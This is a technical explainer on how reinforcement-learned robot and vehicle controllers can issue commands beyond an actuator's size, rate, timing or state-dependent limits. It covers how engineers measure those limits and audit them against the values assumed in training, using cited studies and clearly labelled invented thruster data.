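# Infeasible Commands from Learned Controllers: Checking Actions Against a Platform's Performance Limits

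## How a controller comes to ask for more than the machine can do

A learned controller is a control rule produced by training instead of an engineer's equations. It is usually a neural network (the literature often calls it a "policy") that maps a machine's sensed state to a command such as a thrust, a joint angle or a turn rate. Many are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries commands in a simulator, scores the outcomes with a reward, and adjusts the network to make well-rewarded commands more likely. The platform, meaning the physical machine with its actuators and their firmware, is often involved only at the end of the process.

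A learned controller can output infeasible commands, which are commands that the platform cannot carry out from its present state in the time assumed. Only two things constrain the controller's output: the last layer of the network, which limits the numbers it can produce, and the training environment, which determined what those numbers did in simulation. The controller therefore reflects the platform's real limits only if they were included in at least one of these. The platform's performance envelope is the set of speeds, turn rates, forces and response times it can achieve, and the training envelope is the set that the simulator assumed.

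### The control loop

Sensors report the state, the controller computes a command, a lower layer of software or electronics turns the command into an electrical signal, an actuator (a motor, thruster or control surface) produces force, the platform moves, and the sensors report the new state. On a robot with joints, the lower layer is usually a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which behaves like a spring and damper pulling the joint toward a target angle. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) gives the usual form:

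$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{cmd}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q_{\text{cmd}}$ is the commanded joint angle, $q$ the actual angle, $\dot q$ the joint's speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ the stiffness and damping gains. The PD layer runs faster than the learned controller. In *Fiatlux* (2026), a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder to change a light bulb. Its network sets targets for 53 joints 50 times a second, and the PD layer recomputes the torques 200 times a second.

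"The command" can mean the network's raw output, the joint target or the torque, and a command can be infeasible at one of these stages but ordinary at the next. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) notes that under PD control the joint never reaches its target position during the motion. This is by design, because the target is only a means of producing torque. In *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, Raffin (2025) reports Nico Bohlinger's observation that trained controllers often set targets outside the joint's mechanical range, because a faraway target makes the PD layer push harder, which helps the robot recover from a shove. Although the joint can't reach such a target, the robot still behaves as it did in training if the motor can deliver the torque. The command becomes a problem when the platform's response differs from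 the one that training assumed.

### Four kinds of limit

The simplest limit is on size. An actuator has a largest output, and beyond it a larger command has no further effect (saturation):

$$|u| \le u_{\max}$$

A second limit applies to the change from one command to the next. With a control step of $\Delta t$ and a rate limit $r$,

$$|u_t - u_{t-1}| \le r\,\Delta t$$

A command can be infeasible because it differs too much from the previous one, even when both are well within the size limit. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) attributes the limits on this change in robot joints to motor inertia, amplifier bandwidth and transmission stiffness, and warns that the hardware may silently discard a command that exceeds them, trip its overcurrent protection or suffer permanent damage. The limits differ between joints, so a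 single number for the whole robot will be wrong for some of them. The hip joints of the Unitree H1 humanoid allow 2.2 times the rate of its ankles, and on industrial arms the ratio between joints near the base and joints near the tip can exceed 5 to 1.

A rate limit can also come from software that nobody on the project wrote. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) used a small two-thruster boat that accepts thrust commands from −1 to +1. They probed the signals between its proprietary microcontroller and its motor controllers and found that the microcontroller smooths every change, so going from full reverse to full ahead takes up to about 2 seconds. At ten commands a second, that is an average change of roughly 0.1 per command, while the learned controller's output layer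 permits a change of 2.

Response time is the third limit, and it has two parts. Delay $d$ is the time before anything happens, and lag is the gradual approach afterwards, which a time constant $T$ often describes well enough:

$$T\,\dot y(t) = u(t-d) - y(t)$$

where $y$ is the response. After a sudden change of command, $y$ has covered 63% of the distance at time $d+T$ and 95% at about $d+3T$. Suppose the delay is 0.05 seconds, the time constant 0.1, and the controller runs at 50 Hz. Then about 17 further commands go out before the response to the first is nearly complete. If the simulator assumed that the response was immediate, the command was infeasible in the time assumed, even though the platform gets there in the end. (Lag and rate limits are easy to confuse. A pure lag takes equally long over a small change and a large one, whereas a rate limit takes longer over the large one.)

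Finally, any of these limits can depend on the state $x$ of the platform:

$$u \in U(x)$$

where $U(x)$ is the set of commands that are feasible in that state. Electric motors are an everyday case, since the torque available falls as the motor spins faster. *KlaskTron* (2026), a robot built for a tabletop game, uses a neural network as its motor model. Its builders trained that network on recordings of the real motors at commanded speeds up to 0.7 m/s, and they report that it learned where along the torque–speed curve a commanded acceleration becomes physically unachievable. Battery voltage shifts the curve as well, and *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) cites earlier work that models it inside the control loop for that reason. A simulator that clips torque at one constant value per joint captures the size limit and misses this.

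### A turn rate that is feasible at 160 knots and infeasible at 300

An aircraft in a level turn shows the state-dependent case with almost no machinery. The wings tilt by the bank angle $\varphi$, and the lift $L$ tilts with them. Its vertical part has to hold up the weight, so $L\cos\varphi = mg$. Its horizontal part bends the path, so $L\sin\varphi = mV\omega$, with $V$ the true airspeed and $\omega$ the turn rate. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

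$$\omega = \frac{g\,\tan\varphi}{V}$$

Pilots use the same formula in more convenient units. *Rate of Turn (ROT)* (2009) gives the rate in degrees per second as 1,091 times the tangent of the bank angle, divided by the airspeed in knots.

Suppose the autopilot limits bank to 25 degrees, whose tangent is 0.466. At 160 knots the aircraft can turn at 1,091 × 0.466 / 160, or about 3.2 degrees per second, but at 300 knots it can turn at only 1.7. If a learned controller commands 3 degrees per second (the "standard rate" of instrument flying), the command is within the envelope at 160 knots but far outside it at 300, where the turn would need almost 40 degrees of bank. The highest speed at which the aircraft can make that turn is about 170 knots, which is also where the rules of thumb in Code7700's *turn performance* switch from a standard-rate turn to a 25-degree bank. Human pilots face the same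 constraint. The US Navy training text *Instrument Flight* tells students that, with bank capped at 30 degrees, they will not normally fly standard-rate turns at cruise altitude and airspeed.

The bank limit can also change. AIM (2023), the US Federal Aviation Administration's information manual for pilots, warns of reduced bank angles in turns, especially at higher altitudes, and advises pilots who can choose the limit to select at least 25 degrees. If the limit drops to 15 degrees, the 300-knot aircraft turns at just under 1 degree per second. A range check that accepts any turn rate between −3 and +3 degrees per second would pass the command in all of these cases, because the check's limits are fixed.

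### Where infeasible commands come from

One source of infeasible commands is the controller's output layer. During training, most controllers for continuous commands draw each command from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution whose mean the network computes. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) notes that most training environments expect values in a bounded range, often −1 to 1, but a Gaussian can produce values of any magnitude. With mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 32% of samples fall outside that range. With limits of ±0.02, an example in *Which algorithm is better?*, about 98% fall outside.

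The environment commonly clips such values to the limit before executing them. This protects the simulation but doesn't correct the controller, because commands of 1.2 and 12 earn the same reward once both are past the limit. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (2018) notes that the training algorithm usually ignores the clipping, and derives a correction that lowers the variance of the updates. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) describes a more serious problem, in work on a four-legged robot that rides a skateboard. If the update scores the clipped command but computes the gradient from the unclipped one, it is biased toward out-of-range commands. The bias reinforces itself, because more variance produces more out-of-range samples, which push harder in the same direction.

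Many designs avoid this by passing the output through a squashing function such as tanh, which maps any number into the interval from −1 to 1. This limits only the size of the output. A squashed output can still jump from −1 to +1 in a single step, and it can still command 3 degrees per second at 300 knots. It can also often be near the limits of its range. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) counts a command as near the boundary when it lies in the outer 5% at either end of the range. A raw value of ±1.47 is enough to reach that region, and raw values drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 fall there about 14% of the time after squashing.

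Declaring the limits in the training software may not enforce them. In the forum thread *How to set boundaries for action in reinforcement leaning?*, a user of MathWorks' Reinforcement Learning Toolbox had declared a range of 1 to 5 for two commands and 0 to 1 for a third, but the controller produced 1608, −1463 and −598. An answer posted in June 2025 explained that the toolbox treats the declared limits as metadata for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm), but clips commands to them for three other algorithms, DDPG, TD3 and SAC. MathWorks' own pages don't fully agree with each other. *rlPPOAgent*, the reference page for release R2026b, says that the agent does not enforce the limits and that users must do so in the environment. The user guide, *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) Agent*, limits that warning to custom networks and says that the default agent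 for continuous commands does enforce them. An engineer should probably check the controller's actual outputs rather than rely on either page.

More than one vendor's software has this problem. In *ARS produces actions outside of `action_space` bounds*, a user of the RLlib library found that the clipping was in a different function from the one their code called. Even an enforced limit doesn't prevent infeasible commands if it is set too wide. Raffin examined a standard walking task for the Unitree A1 quadruped in the Isaac Sim simulator and found declared limits of ±100, which after scaling all
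 a joint to move 1,432 degrees from its default angle, about four full turns. PPO's trained outputs stayed far inside those limits, ranging from −4.5 to 7.2, with fewer than 0.1% outside ±5. SAC (soft actor-critic) scales its output to the full declared range, so it swung the simulated legs wildly and learned nothing until Raffin cut the range to about 3% of its size and made a few other changes.

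A perfectly bounded controller can still issue infeasible commands if the simulator was more capable than the machine. If the simulator lets thrust reverse instantly without penalty, and doing so improves the score, training will tend to find and use it. Assuming an instant response is a common simplification. *DOBB* (2026) notes that many learned methods for collision avoidance among many moving agents assume each command takes effect at once, and that their performance can degrade sharply on a vehicle with a finite response. *DRL-Based Pose Control for Double-Ackermann Robots Under Actuation Uncertainties* (2026) compared training with and without this assumption for a robot that steers both axles. One version of the training simulator tracked commanded velocities ideally and immediately, and the other added acceleration limits on wheel steering. In a separate, more realistic simulator,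 the results depended strongly on which version had trained the controller. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) instead uses a motor driver that makes the real joint imitate the simulated one. As the paper states, this requires the physical actuator to be able to follow the prescribed motion within its bandwidth and saturation limits, which the driver can't extend.

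A training envelope that was once right may also become wrong as the machine changes. Batista and colleagues adapted a Kingfisher boat, made by Clearpath Robotics, to collect floating waste in a net. As the net fills, the boat's mass, inertia and drag change, and the controller cannot observe the load directly. Batteries also run down and thrusters weaken, so the team varied thruster effectiveness by up to 10% in training. In field trials, they cut the right thruster's command by half. The controller held that thruster at −1 (full reverse), which was within the declared command range, but in one of fifteen runs the boat still could not turn sharply enough and missed its target on the first pass, then came round and reached it.

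A controller's commands can also become infeasible when someone moves it to a different platform. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) converts each network output into a joint offset by multiplying it by $0.25\,\tau_{\max}/k_p$, where $\tau_{\max}$ is the joint's maximum torque and $k_p$ its stiffness gain on the Unitree G1 humanoid. For a joint at rest in its default position, an output of 1 commands a quarter of the maximum torque and an output of 4 commands all of it. The paper presents this scaling as a way to respect the torque limits, but by this arithmetic it does so only while the outputs stay small enough and the joint stays near its default angle. If the same network and scaling were used on a robot with the same gains and half the torque, the joint would saturate at an output of 2.

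### Infeasible and unsafe are different faults

The research literature often does not separate safety requirements from physical limits. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) lists both as constraints. Under its formal definition, a command is feasible if it violates no constraint now and leaves some way of avoiding violations afterwards. This definition suits the paper's purpose, but it makes a command to hit an obstacle "infeasible" even when the robot arm is physically able to carry it out.

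Feasibility and safety need separate checks. A command to steer a car into a wall is dangerous but feasible, because the car can carry it out. A thrust command of 1.3 is infeasible for a boat that can deliver only 1.0, but it may be harmless if the controller was trained with the same clipping. Passing every feasibility check shows only that the machine will do what the controller commands, not that the commands are safe.

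### Why silent clipping still matters

When a platform simply cuts an excessive command down to what it can do, the vehicle can end up off the path the controller intended. Suppose the controller of the earlier aircraft, flying at 300 knots, commands 3 degrees per second for 30 seconds, enough for a 90-degree turn, and the bank limit silently reduces the rate to 1.7. Ignoring the time needed to roll into the turn, the aircraft turns only 51 degrees in that time, on an arc with a radius of about 5.2 km instead of 2.9. A controller that senses its heading will keep turning until the heading is right, but it can't undo the wider arc. If it began the turn at the last moment when 3 degrees per second would have cleared an obstacle, the actual turn will be too wide to clear it.

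Clipping each command separately can change the kind of motion as well as the amount. Suppose a controller for a two-thruster boat outputs 1.5 on the left and 0.5 on the right. The difference between the two commands turns the boat. Clipping the left command to 1.0 reduces that difference by half but the total by only a quarter.

Many learned controllers also take their own previous command as an input, because it carries information about the actuators that the other sensors don't supply. *Fiatlux* gives that reason, and Batista and colleagues feed back the last two thruster commands in the same way. But the previous command may differ from what the thruster received. Just after a command to reverse from +1 to −1, the input is −1 while the rate limiter is still passing on something close to +1. A controller trained without the limiter has learned to treat that −1 as meaning that reverse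 thrust is already acting. The boat keeps swinging, so the controller commands a larger correction, which arrives late and carries the boat past its heading. Batista and colleagues saw heading oscillations of this sort when they left the limiter out of training.

Clipping causes problems when it happens on the platform but did not happen in training. A learned controller adapts to whatever sits between its output and the simulated motion during training, including PD layers, clips and rate limiters. If the simulator clips in the same place and by the same amount as the machine, the controller has already learned from the reduced response, and out-of-range outputs are mostly harmless.

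## Measuring what the platform can do

A simulator can clip commands at the machine's real limits only if someone has measured them. A sensible order is to test constant commands first, then small steps, full reversals and frequency sweeps, and then to repeat the set at the extremes of speed, load, temperature and battery charge. Each test relies on the ones before it. For example, steps have to stay inside the size limit, and an engineer has to know the lag to distinguish it from a rate limit.

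The test commands should enter the system at the same point as the learned controller's commands will, so that the measurement includes every layer of firmware those commands will pass through. A bench test of the thrusters alone would have missed the rate limiter in the boat's microcontroller. The log should record command and response on the same clock, because any offset between two clocks will look like delay.

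### Constant commands

A steady test holds a command until the response stops changing, then records the force, torque or speed. Stepping through the whole command range gives the size limit and shows where saturation begins. If a command of 0.8 produces as much thrust as 1.0, the top fifth of the range adds no thrust.

In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) tested a robot's joint motor with a 210:1 gearbox by coupling it to a second motor that acted as a brake, with a torque sensor on the common shaft. For a given command, they increased the braking torque and recorded the speeds at which the motor settled. At constant speed no torque goes into accelerating the rotor and gears, so the sensor measures the motor's output directly. The resulting map covers only constant speed, and the team discarded the stretches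 with high acceleration. Braking torques above about 7 to 8 N·m repeatedly damaged the shaft, so the team kept later tests to 5 or 6 N·m, which left few measurements at high load and low speed.

A short steady test overstates what a motor can sustain. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) report that a walking robot often shuts down from heat long before its battery is empty. They fitted a thermal model to two runs of one Unitree Go2 quadruped, and it predicted all twelve motor temperatures with a mean error below 1 °C, including on other robots of the same type and with other gaits, payloads and speeds. A motor's steady temperature follows from its squared torque and its speed, averaged over the gait. An engineer therefore needs two torque limits, one for bursts and one for continuous use.

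Measured thrust also depends on the surroundings, because a rotor produces more thrust near the ground. *AM-Bench* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a simulation suite for drones with arms, models this effect. With its formula and constants, a rotor 0.3 metres above the floor produces about 6% more thrust than in free air, so measurements on a low test stand will overstate the thrust available in free air.

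### Small steps and full reversals

The engineer finds delay and lag by changing the command by a small amount and holding it, and finds the rate limit by sending the actuator from one end of its range to the other. The readings below are invented and describe a thruster whose command and thrust both run from −1 to +1. The command changes at time 0.

| Time (s) | Thrust, small step (0 to 0.10) | Thrust, full reversal (−1 to +1) |
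|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.000 | −1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.000 | −1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.039 | −0.90 |
| 0.15 | 0.063 | −0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.086 | −0.60 |
| 0.35 | 0.095 | −0.40 |
| 0.55 | 0.099 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.100 | 0.80 |
| 1.05 | 0.100 | 0.93 |
| 1.25 | 0.100 | 0.99 |

Neither test shows a response before 0.05 seconds, so the delay is 0.05 seconds. The small step has covered 63% of its distance at 0.15 seconds, so the time constant is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 seconds. In the reversal, the thrust climbs by 1.70 in a straight line from 0.10 to 0.95 seconds, so the rate limit is 1.70 / 0.85 = 2.0 per second. Only the last part of the reversal has the curved shape of a lag.

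The small step contains no trace of the rate limit. A lag moves fastest at the start, when its slope equals the step size $A$ divided by the time constant $T$. For the small step that is 1 per second, half of what the thruster allows. The rate limit $r$ affects the response only if

$$\frac{A}{T} > r, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad A > rT$$

which here means a step larger than 0.2. Someone who tested only with steps of 0.1 would expect a full reversal to be 95% complete after 0.35 seconds. At that time the thrust is still at −0.40, and it reaches the 95% point only after about 1.02 seconds. Reading the time constant off the reversal is just as misleading. The reversal covers 63% of its distance by 0.68 seconds, which suggests a time constant of 0.63 seconds, about six times the true one.

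### Frequency sweeps

A learned controller usually sends commands that never settle, and step tests don't show how the platform follows them. A frequency sweep tests this with a sine-wave command whose frequency slowly rises. The engineer compares the size and timing of the response with those of the command. A lag shrinks the response as the frequency rises, whereas a pure delay only shifts it in time, so the sweep gives a second estimate of each. With a time constant $T$ of 0.10 seconds, the response falls to 71% of the commanded amplitude at $1/(2\pi T)$, or 1.6 Hz. The sweep also reveals resonances, which appear as peaks in the response.

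A low-amplitude sweep can miss the rate limit, just as a small step can. At full amplitude, the invented thruster reaches its rate limit at about 0.3 Hz. At an amplitude of 0.1, it doesn't reach the limit at any frequency, because the lag alone keeps the slope of the response below 1 per second. The engineer therefore needs sweeps at two or more amplitudes. Sweeps still can't replace the steady tests, because they never hold one force for long.

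*Learning coordinated badminton skills for legged manipulators* (2025) combined sine waves of varying frequency with commands for the robot's swing, then adjusted the simulator's friction, damping and rotor inertia until the simulated joints followed the paths recorded from the real joints. Including motion from the real task is generally a good idea because it covers the combinations of speed and force that the controller will use.

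### Repeating the tests at the extremes

These numbers hold only for the conditions of the test. With a low and a high setting for each of speed, load, temperature and battery charge, there are sixteen combinations. Few teams will have time to run every test at all sixteen, so it makes sense to start with those likely to be worst, such as high speed on a low battery for an electric motor.

A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, and this voltage grows with speed. Only the remainder drives current through the windings, and the current produces the torque. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, derive the motor's limit from this balance. Solved for the largest torque in the forward direction, it reads

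$$\tau_{\max}(\omega) = \min\left(\tau_{\text{peak}},\; \frac{K_t}{R}\Big(V_{\text{bus}} - \frac{\omega}{K_v}\Big)\right)$$

where $V_{\text{bus}}$ is the supply voltage, $R$ the winding resistance, $\omega$ the speed, $K_t$ and $K_v$ constants of the motor, and $\tau_{\text{peak}}$ a separate cap on the torque. The paper describes this cap as a recommended value that protects the windings from burning out, so a motor may briefly exceed it.

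Suppose a motor has a peak torque of 40 N·m and a no-load speed of 30 rad/s, and its voltage would allow 60 N·m at standstill. It can deliver the full 40 N·m up to 10 rad/s, but only 20 N·m at 20 rad/s and 10 N·m at 25 rad/s, a quarter of what a simulator with a constant limit of 40 N·m would allow. If the battery voltage drops by 10%, the torque available at 20 rad/s falls by 30%, from 20 to 14 N·m. When the motor brakes, the generated voltage adds to the supply voltage instead of opposing it, so the full 40 N·m is available at all these speeds. A constant limit low enough to be safe at high speed would therefore rule out most of the motor's braking torque.

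Robot description files usually store one torque limit and one speed limit per joint, which together define a rectangle of allowed torques and speeds. Shin and colleagues instead clipped simulated torques to the motors' real operating region when training a controller for KAIST Hound, a 45 kg quadruped. That controller ran at 6.5 m/s on a treadmill. A controller trained without the clipping also reached 6.5 m/s in simulation, but the real robot managed only 4.5 m/s with it and fell at 5 m/s. Below 3 m/s, that controller's torques had stayed inside the motors' real region, so a slow trial would not have exposed the problem.

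The limit applies to the motor, whose speed may not be proportional to the joint's. On Hound, turning the hip changes how fast the knee motor spins relative to the knee, so the team converted joint speeds and torques to motor values before applying the limit.

### Limits that several actuators share

A robot can pass every test on its individual joints and still fail when they all work at once, because they share a battery, wiring and fuses. To find the limits of this shared power supply, the engineer has to load several actuators together while logging voltage and current.

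Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, ran into this with a humanoid that jumps up to monkey bars. The jump drew so much current that the robot browned out, meaning that the voltage fell too low for its electronics to keep running. The team added a battery model to the simulator:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \frac{\Delta t}{T_{\text{rec}}}\Big(\text{clip}\big(V_{\text{nom}} - k_{\text{sag}} S_t,\; V_{\min},\; V_{\text{nom}}\big) - V_t\Big)$$

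$S_t$ is the sum of the torque magnitudes over all joints, and $k_{\text{sag}}$ sets how far the voltage drops for a given sum. The voltage moves toward that lower value with time constant $T_{\text{rec}}$. At each step the simulator multiplies every motor's standstill torque and no-load speed by $V_t/V_{\text{nom}}$, so high torque in the legs also weakens the arms. The team tuned the parameters until the simulated voltage matched logs of real jumps, and penalised low voltage in training. After that the robot didn't brown out in any hardware trial, although in one full sequence the joints' combined mechanical power peaked at 2.11 kW and the voltage dipped to 34.7 V. Summed torque only approximates power, since it doesn't account for speed. The model may need retuning for motions very different from a jump.

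A fuse sets a sharper limit. All the arm joints of the badminton robot share one rated at 8 amperes, and the researchers estimated the total current from the power lost as heat and the mechanical power:

$$I_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_i\left(\frac{\tau_i^2}{K_m^2} + \tau_i\,\omega_i\right) < 8\ \text{A}$$

where $K_m$ is the motor constant, which relates torque to heat loss. A controller trained with this as a constraint never exceeded it on the hardware, while one trained with a mere penalty for high current did exceed it. Where formulas like this are too rough, engineers can fit a model to the current they measure. *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) takes that route because the total draw on the battery depends on interactions between subsystems that are difficult to simulate.

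A simulator can model each joint's limits and still miss a limit that the joints share. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that ran Boston Dynamics' quadruped Spot at 5.2 m/s. The real legs swung forward more slowly than the simulated ones because the knees struggled to produce enough negative torque during the swing. The team attributes this to limits in Spot's power distribution, which their simulator did not include, although they had carefully modelled each knee's own torque limit.

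### Data sheets, fitted equations and learned models

The actuator model that takes the least work comes from the data sheet, and it can be good enough. Shin and colleagues took Hound's voltage and torque limits from the motor's specification and measured only the relation between current and torque, which is nonlinear at high torque. But a data sheet may leave out values the model needs. *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface* (2026) calculates power losses from a motor's data sheet and uses zero for the coefficients the sheet omits, which probably makes the motor look more efficient than it is. A figure on the sheet may also not be a physical limit. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* gives a maximum nominal speed of 1.6 m/s, less than a third of the speed Miller and colleagues reached.

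A fitted equation has the form of a physical model, with parameters estimated from experiments. Miller and colleagues fitted eight parameters for Spot, two for friction and six for the knee's torque–speed curve. They ran four sequences of commands on the robot, five times each, and replayed them in simulation. They then compared how often each joint position, joint speed and command occurred over a whole run, and searched for the parameters that gave the closest match. They did not compare the two paths moment by moment because small errors build up until the paths have little in common. In one direction, the fitted knee delivers 97 N·m up to 9.5 rad/s, and its torque then falls to zero at 25 rad/s. After the team retrained the controller with the fitted values, the robot's top speed rose from 3.8 to 5.2 m/s. The fit may have absorbed part of the power limit missing from the simulation into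 the knee's curve, in which case the values describe the running robot better than they describe the motor.

The third option is a neural network trained on logs. Shin and colleagues report that Hwangbo and colleagues used one in 2019 to predict the actual torque from actuators with built-in springs, whose behaviour is hard to describe with equations. This method needs reliable torque measurements, and Miller and colleagues point out that many robots have no torque sensors. A network can also be badly wrong in conditions that its logs don't cover. One robot can use more than one option. The badminton robot, for example, has a learned model for its legs and fitted equations for its arm.

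Kovalev and colleagues fit their actuator model without a torque sensor. They move a joint with a varied position command, log its angle, and adjust the simulated actuator until the simulated joint follows the same path. Their simulator is differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the error, which makes it practical to fit a network with over a thousand parameters. On a 10-second trajectory not used in the fit, the network's average position error was 7.54 milliradians (0.43 degrees). A model with three parameters came close at 8.73, and the model trained on the steady bench tests had an error of 14.20. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the bench tests because the damaged shafts left a gap in their data, which Kovalev and colleagues acknowledge probably biases the result.

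The team then fitted friction, damping and rotor inertia for a small walking robot called miniPi and trained a controller with those values. Over ten 7-second runs, the robot walked 1.64 metres on average and veered by 27 degrees. With a controller trained on the simulator's default values, it walked 1.12 metres and veered by 109 degrees. Fitting the values therefore worked better than using the defaults, but the experiment doesn't show that it works better than a careful bench test, because the team had no usable bench data for that robot.

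A small position error is weak evidence that a model can identify infeasible commands, because a model can follow ordinary motion closely and still be wrong about a limit that the motion never reached. The network in this study takes only the current target, angle and speed as input, so it can't represent a delay, and the paper leaves rate limits and explicit delay to future work.

In *AM-Bench*, Wang and colleagues estimated the rotor response of a real six-rotor drone from its flight logs and found a time constant of 47.5 milliseconds. They call this "motor delay", but it is a lag in the sense used here. They also looked for a rate limit, but the logs showed no repeatable plateau in how fast the rotors changed speed, so they assumed a cap of 0.75 of full rotor speed per second. They then made a simulated drone follow two vertical paths with the lag and the cap each switched on or off. The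 lag raised the tracking error from 0.14 to 0.58 cm on the slower path and from 1.96 to 2.33 cm, or 19%, on the faster one. The cap changed the error by no more than 0.01 cm on either path, and no rotor reached its thrust limit of 23 newtons.

These errors compare one simulation with another, so they indicate how much a lag matters but don't confirm that it is 47.5 milliseconds. They also provide almost no evidence about the cap. By the rule $A > rT$, the cap acts only when the commanded rotor speed differs from the actual one by more than 0.75 × 0.0475, or about 3.6% of full speed, and smooth paths presumably seldom require that. In a violent manoeuvre, the cap would matter much more than the lag. With the cap, a rotor needs 1.3 seconds to go from standstill to full speed, whereas the lag alone would take it 95% of the way in 0.14 seconds. Only a test with large, sudden changes could show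 whether the model with the cap or the one with the lag alone is closer to the truth.

### The record to keep

The measurements are useful later only if the record says where each number came from. For the invented thruster it might look like this, with thrust as a fraction of its value on a full battery:

| Limit | State and test conditions | Measured | Uncertainty | Margin | Value to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
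| Largest thrust | Full battery, boat tethered, 10 runs | 1.00 | ±0.03 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Largest thrust | Battery at 20%, boat tethered, 10 runs | 0.85 | ±0.03 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Rate limit (per second) | Full reversals, both directions, 10 runs each | 2.0 | ±0.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Delay (s) | Steps of 0.1, 20 runs | 0.05 | ±0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Time constant (s) | Steps of 0.1, 20 runs | 0.10 | ±0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

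The two thrust rows give thrust at two levels of battery charge, and more rows would show more fully how thrust varies with charge. The uncertainty covers sensor error and the scatter between runs. The margin covers what the tests left out, such as wear or differences between two thrusters of the same model. The engineer sets the margin by judgement and should explain the choice in the record. The engineer subtracts both the uncertainty and the margin from the measured thrust and rate, but adds them to the measured delay and time constant, because a slower response is the unfavourable case.

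Each entry should also state whether the number is measured, fitted, copied from a data sheet or assumed, as the rotor cap in *AM-Bench* was. It should also state where the tested range ends. Kovalev and colleagues' bench data, for example, don't support claims about torques above about 6 N·m. The record should include the firmware version, since an update can change a rate limit even if the hardware stays the same.

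## Comparing the limits assumed in training with the measured ones

The measurement record is most useful next to the values that the simulator used. Wherever the two differ, the controller may have learned to rely on a response that the platform can't give. Suppose the simulator made the thrust of the invented thruster follow each command at once. The audit might then look like this:

| Limit | Assumed in training | Measured | Difference | Likely symptom |
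|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest thrust, full battery | 1.00 | 1.00 | None | None |
| Largest thrust, battery at 20% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 15% weaker | Late, wide turns near the end of a mission |
| Rate limit | None | 2.0 per second | A full reversal takes about 1 s instead of 0 | Heading swings from side to side, wasted energy |
| Delay | 0 s | 0.05 s | 0.05 s longer | Overshoot |
| Time constant | 0 s | 0.10 s | 0.10 s longer | Overshoot |
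| Commands per second | 20 | 10 | Half as many | Late corrections, overshoot |

The last column gives predictions to check in later tests. It can't be used to identify the cause of a vehicle's behavior, because a delay, a lag and a rate limit can all make it overshoot. Counting the commands sent before the platform catches up gives a rough ranking of the timing rows. At ten commands a second, the count is one or two for the delay and time constant together, and about ten for a full reversal.

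The table may also need rows for dead zones (ranges of small commands that produce no response) and errors in torque tracking. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists both among the mismatches that make actual motion differ from commanded motion.

### Where to find the assumed values

Some assumed values, such as torque caps and damping, are in the simulator's settings. Others are defaults that nobody wrote down. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that many simulators advance the physics only after the controller has returned a command. The assumed delay is then zero, even if no settings file mentions one. The real machine keeps moving during sensing, computation and communication. The safest approach is probably to run the small step and the full reversal on the simulated actuator too, and read the assumed limits off its response.

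A mismatch can also arise in the scaling between the network's output and the physical command. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a controller for a soft robotic fish whose single motor bends the tail through tendons. One of the network's outputs sets the tail-beat frequency as a fraction of a maximum. This maximum was 4 Hz in training, but the team set it to 6 Hz on the robot, so every commanded frequency was 1.5 times what it should have been. A check of the network's raw outputs would not have caught this, because the error arose when those outputs were scaled.

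Control frequency also needs a row, since either raising or lowering it can affect performance. In tests across many gain settings, *Tune to Learn* (2026) found that 21.8% of transfers to the real robot failed through jitter at 100 Hz. At 10 Hz the figure was 5.0%, because the joints had more time to settle between commands. But a lower frequency also makes corrections slower. In *DRL-Based Pose Control for Double-Ackermann Robots Under Actuation Uncertainties*, reducing it from 40 to 20 Hz lowered a steering robot's success rate from 92% to 74% in the more realistic of two simulators.

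When a controller is trained on recordings, its training envelope comes from the recorded machines and how people drove them. There are no simulator settings to inspect, but the engineer can extract the largest commands, the fastest changes and the typical response times for each platform from the data. These figures show only what the operators commanded, so the machines may have been capable of more.

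### A boat whose simulator lacked the rate limiter

Batista and colleagues measured how much harm a single wrong limit can do. The boat's microcontroller had a rate limiter that would have been hard to detect from motion data, since a slow thruster and a heavy hull both make a boat respond late. The team found it in the microcontroller's output signals and built it into the training simulator and into Gazebo, a second simulator with independent physics. They also trained another controller the same way, but without the limiter in its training simulator.

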